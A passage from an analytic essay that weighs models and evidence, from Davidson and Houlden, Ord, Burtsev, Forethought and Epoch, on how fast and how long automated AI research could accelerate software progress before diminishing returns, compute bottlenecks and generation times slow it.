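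|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research at the start (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of all AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden assume that AI systems have the same effect as replacing each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable researchers who think 30 times as fast. Their measure of software progress includes improvements that make AI systems smarter, and it counts such an improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would. By this measure, they think software had recently been doubling every three months.

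The input p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of parallel research labour doubles. It equals λ, which they set at 0.6, multiplied by labour's share of the contribution to research, which they set at 0.5. Their r includes the same discount for fixed hardware, so the threshold for acceleration remains 1. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the previous one. This is the same rule as in the worked example, since λ(1/r − 1) equals β − λ.

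Their model differs from the worked example mainly in that r falls, instead of staying constant, as software approaches what they call effective limits, beyond which no further improvement is possible.

### How far away the limits are

Software improvements must have limits, since no program could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a leading scientist. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away those limits are by comparing AI training with human learning. They assume that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, or about 10^24 over 30 years of learning. They guess that training the first AI systems able to automate AI research would take around 10^28 calculations, which would make these systems 10,000 times less efficient at learning than people. Because both numbers are uncertain, they use a range of 100 to 1,000,000 times.

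Human learning is not at the limit either. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which an artificial learner might improve on it:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of the same size | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| More of the data relevant to the job | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better-quality data | 3- to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3- to 100-fold |
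| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3- to 10-fold |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3- to 30-fold |
| Better coordination between copies | 3- to 10-fold |

Together, these gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was too high, partly because some of the gains might overlap, so they lowered the upper limit to 10. Adding the gap between AI systems and people brings the total to between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude. They treat each order of magnitude as a year of AI progress because the effective computation used in AI development, which combines hardware and software gains, had been growing roughly tenfold a year.

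The largest item on the list shows how speculative this is. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, if we count one per second. A rule of thumb for language models is to train on about 20 pieces of data per adjustable connection. If this rule applied to brains, people would learn from far too little data for the size of their brains. But brains work very differently from language models, and one piece of data per second is a fairly arbitrary way to count what a person sees and hears.

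There is also no precedent for gains this large. Davidson and Houlden mention that the efficiency of training a system as good as GPT-2 improved about 100-fold in three years, and that Epoch reports no gain much larger than this over any period. They partly answer this objection by noting that their estimate is about getting more ability from a fixed amount of computation. There may be much more room for that than for training an existing ability with ever less computation, which soon runs into hard limits.

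We should probably treat the estimate as a reason to think that software could improve far beyond the human level, without putting much weight on the numbers 6 and 16. The lower bound is especially suspect, because it means that in every simulation the limits are at least six years of AI progress away.

### Why limits matter when r starts above 1

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. Progress stops accelerating once r drops below 1, which happens well before software reaches the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. When the limit is eleven years' worth of AI progress away, that is slightly less than two years' worth. If r starts at 2, it drops below 1 halfway there. Even if r starts at 3.6, the top of their range, it drops below 1 with more than a quarter of the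 distance left.

In the median case, crossing the threshold is hardly noticeable. At first, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. Halfway to the limit, each takes 15% longer than the last, and nine tenths of the way there, each takes more than four times as long as the last. So in the model, progress stays roughly steady for a long time, first speeding up slightly and then slowing down slightly, before it slows sharply.

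Progress made before full automation also uses up some of the room for improvement. Davidson and Houlden would have put r at about 1.7 for 2025 software, but they lowered it to 1.2 because they expected ordinary research to use up three of the roughly ten remaining orders of magnitude by 2030.

This matters for forecasts that keep r constant. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at about 1.4, the average of recent estimates, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, without any initial speed-up, and progress reaches the tenfold pace after 8.5 doublings. They acknowledge that r must eventually fall below 1 and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does.

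Their result changes a lot if r falls as it does in Davidson and Houlden's model. With limits eleven orders of magnitude away, an r that starts at 1.4 falls to the threshold after about ten doublings. The pace of progress would then peak at four to five times its starting level instead of rising tenfold. The calculation also uses a λ of 1.4, although λ is at most 1 in the standard model. With a λ of 0.5 and the same r, the peak would be only 1.7 times the starting pace.

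However, Davidson and Houlden chose to have r fall in equal steps for convenience, and they say this could be too aggressive or too conservative. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord illustrates a ceiling with a logistic curve, where growth stays close to exponential until software is near the ceiling. The growth rate halves only when software reaches half the ceiling. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level, the growth rate would still be at 90% of its initial value after a 100,000-fold improvement, or almost 17 doublings. In the worked example with r at 0.7, by contrast, the growth rate halves after fewer than five doublings.

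The claim about short explosions is strongest if progress roughly follows a logistic curve, because diminishing returns would then be irrelevant for most of a long, fast, nearly exponential climb. But evidence from other fields doesn't fit this pattern. Chip researchers needed steadily more effort for each doubling over several decades, rather than suddenly needing much more near a ceiling. A gradual decline in returns seems a better default for AI software, perhaps combined with a ceiling.

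Progress could also stop long before the limits that Davidson and Houlden describe. Ord lists several other possible ceilings. The best possible neural network might be far worse than the best possible algorithm, or the available training data might lack information about some subjects. An AI system might also become so large and complex that it gets harder to change, and its progress would then end well short of any optimal design. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that even Bostrom expected his model of an explosion with an 18-month singularity to fail near the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner".

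Ord thinks the speed of progress is particularly likely to hit its own limit, because each round of self-improvement takes some minimum amount of time. He suggests that an explosion might therefore have several phases. Progress would accelerate as AI systems take over the research, settle into a very fast exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and level off as software approaches its ceiling. So progress could be exponential in the middle of an explosion as well as at the start.

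### Three years of AI progress in one

Davidson and Houlden report their results in years of *all* AI progress at recent rates, including progress from more hardware. They assume that software accounted for half of it, so three years of AI progress within a year means six years of software progress. By this measure, the 5.1 years of software progress in the top row of the worked example's table would be only about two and a half years of AI progress.

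In the simulations, the explosion compresses at least three years of AI progress into one year 57% of the time and into four months 41% of the time. For at least ten years of progress, the figures are 18% and 12%. Davidson and Houlden advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. They conclude that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before and might be more than ten times as fast. They rule out progress thirty times as fast unless how AI works changes radically.

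Three years of progress is a lot. It took about three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, to the first version of ChatGPT. This progress would also start from a much higher level. Six years of progress would be a millionfold increase in effective computation. Davidson and Houlden cite a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that this might allow a thousand times as many copies of the AI, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable.

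Davidson and Houlden tested two variations on their model. In the first, AI companies must use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, because accelerating progress leaves less time to train each new system. This slows the acceleration, but changes the probability of three years of progress in one year by only about a percentage point. In the second, AI systems gradually speed up research before full automation, which uses up some of the easy improvements in advance. They say their broad conclusion still holds in this case.

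They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn of "garbage in, garbage out". Some of its assumptions, especially constant hardware, make the explosion look smaller than it might be. Others make it look bigger, including the assumptions that there are no pauses to check that new systems are safe and that each increase in effective computation improves AI as much as in the past. The model also assumes smooth progress, so it can't represent a research paradigm that stops working soon after automation, or a new one that works much better.

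If software progress kept its initial speed for a year, without accelerating or slowing, three years of AI progress in that year would require an initial speed-up of at least sixfold. Davidson and Houlden's range gives equal probability to each doubling between 2 and 32, so the chance of a speed-up that large is 60%. The full simulation, which includes assumptions about returns and limits, gives a 57% chance of three years of progress in one year.

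Returns can still change the outcome of an individual simulation, by making up for a slow start or cutting short a fast one. Over a year these effects nearly cancel out across simulations, so the chance of three years of AI progress in one year depends mostly on the estimate of the initial speed-up. They cancel less well when more progress has to fit into less time. Three years of progress in four months would require a constant 18-fold speed-up. The chance of that is only 21%, about half the chance the simulation gives for that much progress. Ten years in four months would require a constant 60-fold speed-up, well above the top of the estimated range, so the simulation's 12% chance of that outcome must come entirely from runs in which progress accelerates.

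## How large the first speed-up is and how long it can hold

The argument for a short burst assumes a large initial speed-up, which Davidson and Houlden put at between twofold and 32-fold. That range runs from a change that would be hard to notice in a year of AI news to one without precedent in the history of research. The size of the speed-up depends on how much faster a much larger research workforce can make progress without a matching increase in hardware. How long it lasts depends on diminishing returns and on how quickly companies can turn one AI system into the next.

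### A thousand times as many researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, the hardware of one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers, so the workforce might grow about a thousandfold, though hardware used to run AI researchers can't also run their experiments.

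In the growth model, the pace of research is proportional to L^λ, where L is the size of the research workforce. A thousandfold larger workforce speeds up research 178-fold if λ is 0.75, 32-fold if λ is 0.5, and only eightfold if λ is 0.3, the value Davidson and Houlden use after allowing for fixed hardware.

Adding researchers brings less than proportional gains because those who work in parallel duplicate each other's work and can't use what the others are about to learn. Copies of a single AI system may duplicate more work than people do, because they tend to think of the same things.

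Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, writes in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that a researcher gains a lot from three or four AI agents working on different parts of a problem. Some people can get value out of 30 or 40, but few could come up with 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI systems that manage other AI systems to have the same difficulty.

He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If 5% of a job has to happen in sequence, adding parallel workers can make the job at most 20 times as fast, because that 5% still takes the same amount of time.

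Instead of running more copies of an AI system, a company could run fewer copies at higher speed, and a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Greater ability may help even more. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee rather than its median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that counting copies misses much of what better AI systems would contribute. However, neither speed nor ability shortens an experiment that has to run for a month.

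### When automation arrives gradually

If AI systems take over research a few tasks at a time, much of the acceleration will happen before full automation. Suppose AI assistance doubles the pace of software progress every year for the three years before full automation. Those three years would bring about ten years of progress at the original pace. Researchers would then have used up about seven more years' worth of easy ideas by the time of full automation than they would have without the acceleration, and the last step of automation may add little speed.

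On the opposing view, gradual automation only makes the acceleration start sooner. The easy improvements are gone because they have already been made, and AI is correspondingly better. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord expects the growth rate to keep climbing as AI takes over the research, rather than jump at the end.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models both effects. As AI improves, a larger share of the potential gains from AI research makes it through testing, training and deployment into the next system, but the room for improvement shrinks. Burtsev divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder, and calls the result the recursive reproduction number. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1, and fades if it is below 1. In the growth model,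 λ is the strength of the feedback and β is the rate at which research gets harder, so this number would equal r.

In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number starts at 0.75. It passes 1 about a tenth of the way to the limit of the current research approach, peaks at about 1.06 and drops below 1 again about three tenths of the way. Burtsev places human-level general AI halfway to the limit, so the self-amplifying period ends well before that point, as someone worried about gradual automation would predict.

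Yet in this scenario the feedback still cuts the time to general AI from 24 years to 13, and the further step to superintelligence from 72 years to 12. When Burtsev makes the feedback five times as strong, general AI arrives after four and a half years and superintelligence less than six months later.

Burtsev chose these numbers as illustrations, and only the 24-year starting point has any connection to data (surveys of experts). So we can't use the scenarios to judge which course is likely. But they show that using up easy improvements early can end the acceleration without undoing the progress it brought.

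If a burst would be dangerous because people would have no time to respond, gradual automation, with several years of increasing speed, is much better than a sudden jump. It is less reassuring if the danger comes from how capable AI ends up being.

A growth spurt can also stop because AI has automated only part of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a case in which AI helps to improve only one of two processes that training requires. If each process uses half of the computing power, making one of them ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency only 1.8-fold. Even making it infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. The spurt could resume once AI systems learned to improve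 the other process too.

### Labour and hardware as substitutes

If extra thinking can't make up for missing experiments, a thousandfold larger workforce on the same hardware will mostly wait in line.

The elasticity of substitution measures how much the mix of two inputs changes when their relative price changes. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of hardware and companies respond by using 2% more hardware per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, and those with an elasticity below 1 are complements. Butter and margarine are substitutes for a bakery because it can replace one with the other. Bakers and ovens are complements because a tenth baker adds hardly any bread if the bakery has only one oven.

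Forethought applies a standard economic formula to AI research, giving labour and hardware equal weight. The table shows how much faster research goes under this formula if labour increases and hardware stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up from 1,000 times as much labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32-fold | No limit |
| 0.91 | 18-fold | About 1,000-fold |
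| 0.83 | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.71 | 5-fold | 6-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |

Estimates from other parts of the economy imply maximum speed-ups between about 2-fold and 100-fold. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which Epoch has used to argue that a software explosion would die out early. At that value, an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast. That is roughly the constant speed needed to get three years of AI progress in one year, with no extra speed to offset ideas getting harder to find.

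### The same companies, two opposite answers

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first estimate of this elasticity for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected figures on staff, wages, computing power and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They then looked at how the amount of research hardware per employee changed as hardware got cheaper relative to wages.

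In the first specification, research depends on the total amount of computing power. The price of computing power fell steeply relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 2.58. At that value the two would be strong substitutes, and a shortage of computing power would not cap the speed-up.

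In the second specification, research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training runs. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages because training runs grew faster than computing power got cheaper. Companies still shifted spending from wages towards experiments, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

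The two results differ because the price of "hardware" fell under one definition and rose under the other. Neither result is very secure, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research hardware. They assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second specification, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They warn that this could make their estimate badly wrong.

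Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that suggests a very different ratio, with experiments taking up 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Getting the ratio wrong by the same factor every year would hardly affect the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over time could distort it a lot.

The first result also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of hardware. With a different method, the elasticity drops from 2.58 to 0.89, which crosses the threshold from substitutes to weak complements. They still describe the result as qualitatively similar. That is fair enough for a short burst, because in Forethought's formula an elasticity of 0.89 limits the speed-up to around 300-fold, and that limit is too high to matter at first.

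The first specification has better data, but there is an argument for the second. If total computing power were what mattered, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right. The paper is most useful for showing the need to find out whether AI research requires experiments that keep growing with the largest models.

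### Doing more with fewer experiments

Forethought argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on AI systems of a given ability with the same hardware. Both inputs to research, labour and experiments, then grow as software improves. In the growth model, this moves the threshold for acceleration back to r = 1, even if the two inputs are perfect complements.

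The reply fails if experiments have to stay close to the size of the largest training runs. Better algorithms then make the experiments more powerful, but they make the largest models more powerful by the same factor, so the company can't run any more near-frontier experiments than before.

Forethought answers that the world can run considerably fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs grew much faster than the total supply of computing power for AI. If these experiments were an essential input, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is a strong objection to an elasticity near zero, but a weaker one to an elasticity of 0.7 or 0.8, because research staff and total hardware both grew quickly over the same period and could have made up for the loss.

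Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI systems might get better at making such predictions. But researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales, which would fit Josephson's findings.

Forethought expects AI researchers to also get more out of each experiment by choosing experiments more carefully, stopping unpromising ones early and optimising every part of the software involved. A washing-machine factory has few comparable ways to substitute thinking for equipment, so estimates from manufacturing may exaggerate the bottleneck. Those estimates also come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an explosion would multiply it by a thousand or more. This makes them poor evidence that the bottleneck in AI research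 is severe, but it isn't evidence that the bottleneck is mild.

Based on these considerations and conversations with AI researchers, Forethought considers a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible. It estimates that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and says the exact value within this range makes little difference until AI labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude.

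That last claim is too generous. In the table, a thousandfold increase in labour gives a speed-up of 10-fold at one end of the range and 32-fold at the other. This threefold difference is substantial because the size of a burst depends heavily on its initial speed.

Forethought tentatively gives a 10–40% chance of at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training computation within a year on fixed hardware. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a 15% chance of a gain of about the same size. This falls within Forethought's range, so the two estimates are closer than one would expect from their arguments.

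### Frictions inside AI companies

Lambert doubts that AI systems will be good at the research that matters most. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he describes AI research as messy work in which people look through data, develop intuitions and risk large training runs on a hunch. While developing the language model Tülu 3, his team found that training it on a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He considers this a lucky find that nobody could have made by steadily improving a score.

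AI agents are already good at raising a single score, such as a model's accuracy in predicting text. The best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He also recalls that researchers were excited about automated machine learning during his doctorate, hoping that software would find better model designs, but that it never changed his job.

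Lambert also objects that companies are unlikely to give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of resources to experiment with on their own. Companies need their chips to serve paying customers, and research leaders compete for the rest. He thinks the improvements AI systems now make use less than a million dollars' worth of resources a day. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, with AI central to research but some of its potential gains lost at every step.

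The first objection is mainly a reason to expect full automation to come later. An AI system without research intuition can't yet do all the work of human researchers, so it would not start the burst. The objection could still matter after full automation if AI systems matched typical researchers but not the best ones.

The second objection applies even after full automation, because a company could have enough chips to run millions of AI researchers but use most of them for something else. Lambert himself doesn't consider this a large obstacle. If AI researchers were clearly producing better models, a company that denied them chips would risk falling behind its competitors. Safety concerns might be a more lasting reason to withhold chips.

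### How long each round takes

Even with enough labour and hardware, improvements take time to feed back into research. Ord shows that this generation time limits how explosive growth can be.

If every round of the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, as Ord expects, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so capability can't reach infinity by that date. Equations like the growth model don't include this limit because every tiny improvement in them speeds up research immediately.

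For example, suppose each round adds the square of the current level. A system at level 10 builds one at level 110, which builds one at 12,210, which builds one at about 149 million. The same rule gives a singularity in a continuous model, but with rounds of fixed length, growth is far faster than exponential and always finite. Showing that a singularity is impossible therefore does almost nothing to rule out an intelligence explosion.

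A singularity would require infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. That happens if each round takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's example, but not if the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, because that sum grows without limit.

An AI agent can already complete a round of improvement in seconds by rewriting the software tools around it, but Ord expects gains of this kind to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Training a new model takes much longer, and Chan and colleagues report that training runs can currently last three months or more. If each round took three months, four rounds in a year would raise software efficiency 16-fold if each doubled it, or 10,000-fold if each increased it tenfold.

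A minimum time per generation is a bigger problem for a very short explosion. If each generation takes three months, a six-month explosion contains only two, so each would have to bring a very large gain. Companies could avoid this by repeatedly improving the same model with further post-training, or by using better algorithms to shorten training runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

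Burtsev finds a similar limit on how fast small improvements can be amplified. As research gets faster, the delay before an improvement appears in a new AI system becomes the bottleneck. In Burtsev's main scenarios, this delay is six months, so the effect of an extra improvement takes at least six months to double if the reproduction number is 2, and at least 1.9 years if it is 1.2. Adding researchers can't push amplification past this limit unless they also shorten the delay.

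### Ord's four phases

Ord numbers the phases of an intelligence explosion from 0 to 3. In phase 0, people still do the research, and progress is exponential at human speed. In phase 1, progress accelerates as AI systems take over and shorten the generation time. Phase 2 begins once the generation time nears its minimum, and progress is then exponential at machine speed. Phase 3 is the levelling off near the ceiling.

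The fast growth in phase 2 is exponential because Ord assumes that every round multiplies capability by the same factor, which he finds quite plausible. A minimum generation time doesn't by itself make growth exponential. If every round instead added the same *amount*, growth in phase 2 would be linear, and if r were below 1, the percentage gain would shrink from the first fully automated round. Phase 2 is therefore not evidence that a short explosion would finish before diminishing returns matter, since it assumes that they don't set in for a while.

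Burtsev's model has no such steady phase, because research gets continuously harder as AI nears the limit of the current approach. The reproduction number eventually falls to zero, so every self-amplifying period ends. But a new architecture or training method could move the limit further away and start another self-amplifying period. An intelligence explosion might then consist of several bursts separated by slower periods, and a fizzle could be temporary.

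Burtsev also shows that feedback can be stronger across an industry than within any one company. In one scenario, three research groups sustain amplification together by sharing their improvements freely, though none could do so alone. They get from general AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for a group of secretive companies that put in more effort. These numbers are again illustrative, but the scenario shows that weak feedback within one company would not be enough to rule out an intelligence explosion.

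### If hardware keeps growing

Real companies would go on buying chips during and after a burst. In the growth model, more hardware raises the growth rate of software, while fishing out lowers it. If r is below 1 and hardware grows exponentially, the two effects eventually balance:

software doublings per year = hardware doublings per year × r/(1 − r)

If hardware keeps growing, software progress therefore settles into steady exponential growth instead of fizzling out, at a rate that depends on r. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or 1.7 doublings. If the hardware used for AI research grew at that rate and r were 0.7, software efficiency would settle at four doublings a year. That is a 16-fold annual gain, much faster than the threefold gain the worked example assumes before automation. With r at 0.3, it would settle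 at 0.7 doublings a year, about half the pre-automation rate.

If AI labour can't make up for missing experiments, research effort grows only as fast as the hardware, and software doubles r times for each doubling of hardware. With r at 0.7, software would double 1.2 times a year, a 2.3-fold gain. Progress would continue indefinitely but more slowly than before automation.

Hardware growth has much less effect on the burst. In the worked example with a tenfold initial speed-up and r = 0.7, software efficiency would grow 25-fold before its growth rate halved, while hardware would grow only 1.7-fold. New chips would slightly delay the slowdown but mostly determine what happened after it.

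Hardware may also be unable to keep growing this fast. Cunningham and colleagues point to possible limits on electricity, capital and economic growth. But better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, and this loop already operates within individual companies.

Burtsev gives an example of how hardware could hold back the use of AI even when the software is ready. Suppose superintelligence needs a hundred times as much computing power as general AI, and that when general AI arrives there is twice as much hardware as it needs. If hardware capacity grew by 28% a year, it would take almost 16 years to reach the level superintelligence needs, four years longer than the software would take in Burtsev's weaker scenario. If capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, it would take just over three years.

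## What early growth in AI can and cannot show

All of these calculations depend on uncertain estimates, so another approach is to look at the record of AI progress, which has been roughly exponential for years. This record is evidence against strong diminishing returns only if they would have slowed progress by now. Whether they would have depends on how much the possible growth curves differ near the start and on what has driven the growth so far.

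### Four curves with the same start

Suppose software efficiency doubles every month. It reaches 8 times its starting level after three months, 64 times after six and 512 times after nine. Now take an S-curve that starts from the same level at practically the same growth rate, but has a ceiling K at 1,000 times the start. The usual formula for such a curve is:

A(t) = K/(1 + (K − 1)·e^(−kt))

Here k is the growth rate far below the ceiling. The table compares the S-curve and the exponential with two paths from the growth model, one with r = 0.7 and one with r = 1.2. Both paths have λ = 0.5 and the same growth rate on the first day.

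| Months | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | Growth model, r = 0.7 | Growth model, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 20 | 165 |
| 9 | 512 | 339 | 53 | 6,700 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 119 | 1.4 million |

After six months, the S-curve is only 6% below the exponential. Someone who had watched it until then would have seen almost six doublings and had no warning that only about four more were possible. By the ninth month, the growth rate has fallen by a third, and over the next three months the curve rises 2.4-fold instead of eightfold. Thorstad's population example is a real case in which a long record of growth misled people this way.

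Diminishing returns are unusually hard to detect on an S-curve, because they have little effect until progress nears the ceiling. With r at 0.7, by contrast, growth is visibly slower than exponential within three months. The argument from early exponential progress is therefore partly right, because a few doublings of good data would reveal diminishing returns if they set in gradually and if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of hardware.

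AI's record so far doesn't meet those conditions. People did most of the research, and steady growth in staff and hardware can keep progress exponential even when r is low, so a straight line on a logarithmic chart is compatible with any of the last three columns of the table.

### What a finite range of returns can show

We could try to avoid this problem by measuring the returns directly and ignoring the shape of the curve. Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this has limits too.

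Suppose the speed of improvement depends only on the current level of capability, so that dA/dt = f(A). The time needed for each small step upwards is the size of the step divided by the speed at that level. Adding up all the steps gives the total time to reach infinity:

total time = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

The model has a singularity if the total time needed to rise through all levels of capability is finite. As long as capability keeps rising, any limited range of levels takes a finite time to cross, whatever the returns. Whether there is a singularity therefore depends on the returns at all the levels nobody has reached yet. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of f, measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

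The growth model makes such an assumption, because its exponents stay constant. Suppose instead that f(A) is A·log(A), a form Ord thinks is plausible if each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the total number grows. A 1% increase in A then raises the speed of improvement by (1 + 1/log A)%, which is 1.14% when A is 1,000. A researcher who measured 1.14 at that point and assumed it was constant would predict a singularity, but the figure falls towards 1 as A grows, and no singularity occurs.

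Growth in this case is still very fast. Ord gives another example in which a measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year but never reach a singularity.

Ord's result is about explosions in this strict mathematical sense, and it does less to undermine predictions of a burst. A burst needs good returns only over the next several doublings, so measuring returns just before full automation would be quite informative. Ord treats measured returns above the threshold as limited evidence for an explosion, and returns below it as limited evidence against one. He also recommends watching how the returns change over time, and how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. Near the threshold, small differences in returns lead to very different outcomes, and the measurements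 are noisy.

### Exponential on one scale and linear on another

Growth can be exponential on one measure but not on another, as with chess ratings. If a measure A grows exponentially, then log(A) grows linearly, even though both measures describe the same systems. Ord points out that AI progress could show increasing returns on one fairly natural scale and diminishing returns on another.

Researchers make this choice routinely. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons because this makes their growth roughly linear. Its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, rises roughly linearly without this conversion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines AI capability as the exponential of this index for mathematical convenience, so a rise of 14 points in a year is a 1.2-million-fold increase in capability. The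 linear and exponential descriptions are both valid, but neither shows whether research is getting harder.

Software efficiency is a better measure for that question because its scale has a practical meaning. If efficiency doubles, the same task takes half the computing power. Ord also shows that taking the logarithm of a measure can change whether its growth counts as faster than exponential, but not whether it reaches infinity by a given date.

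Some measures can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures, which becomes infinite when a machine stops failing, even though the share of tasks it gets right has only risen to 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer tasks METR tests, but the AI might still be bad at learning on the job or having original ideas. Rapid growth in time horizons is therefore weak evidence that AI research in general has good returns.

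### The capability index since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is probably the best public record of overall AI progress. According to Epoch AI, it rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizons show a similar change, with growth speeding up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch warns that the index is very uncertain before 2023.

The timing makes feedback an unlikely explanation. The acceleration roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which models learn from whether their attempts succeed. A new method discovered mainly by people is a simpler explanation than feedback. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, only in February 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues say the evidence available then didn't clearly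 show that AI sped up engineering at all.

Epoch AI finds that the highest scores have risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't use reasoning. If feedback had become strong during 2025 and 2026, we might expect the line to curve upwards. The lack of a curve is evidence against a large acceleration so far, although noise or the delay between faster research and better models could hide a small one. Feedback may also have been offsetting the growing difficulty of making progress.

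Growing inputs can account for most or all of the slope. Epoch AI uses the index together with data on training to estimate how much progress came from more computing power and how much from better software. We can make a rough version of this estimate with the figures Cunningham and colleagues collect. Their regression implies that a tenfold increase in training computation adds about 15 points. The computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which would add 9 to 10.5 points a year. Software would then account for about a third of the slope or less.

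This split may overstate hardware's contribution, because models trained with more computation also tend to have newer software. But the software gains required growing inputs too. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. If r for all research inputs together is around 1, this growth is enough to explain the usual estimate of threefold annual software progress without any help from AI systems doing research.

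Companies were still buying more computing power in late 2026. According to a November entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. According to another entry, Anthropic's spending on computing power is increasing fourfold a year. More agents can speed up research, but any growth in their number that comes from adding hardware would stop if the amount of hardware were fixed.

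The index also can't give early warning of a ceiling. If effective computation (hardware multiplied by software efficiency) followed the S-curve in the table above, the index would be 0.4 points below the exponential trend after six months and 2.7 points below it after nine. Both gaps are smaller than the width of Epoch's 90% interval for OpenAI's o1, which is 2.8 points. A trend through many models is more precise than a single model's score, but the first six doublings would still look much the same on either curve.

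### What AI companies report about their own research

Capability scores combine the effects of hardware, people and AI, so researchers also look for direct signs that AI is speeding up research. Most of these signs come from AI companies or their employees' impressions. The table lists the main figures that Chan et al. and Cunningham et al. cite.

| Measure | Reported figure | Where it comes from |
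|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Reported by Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Roughly eightfold increase from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Reported by Anthropic |
| Gain in productivity from using Claude | About fourfold | Self-assessed by Anthropic staff |
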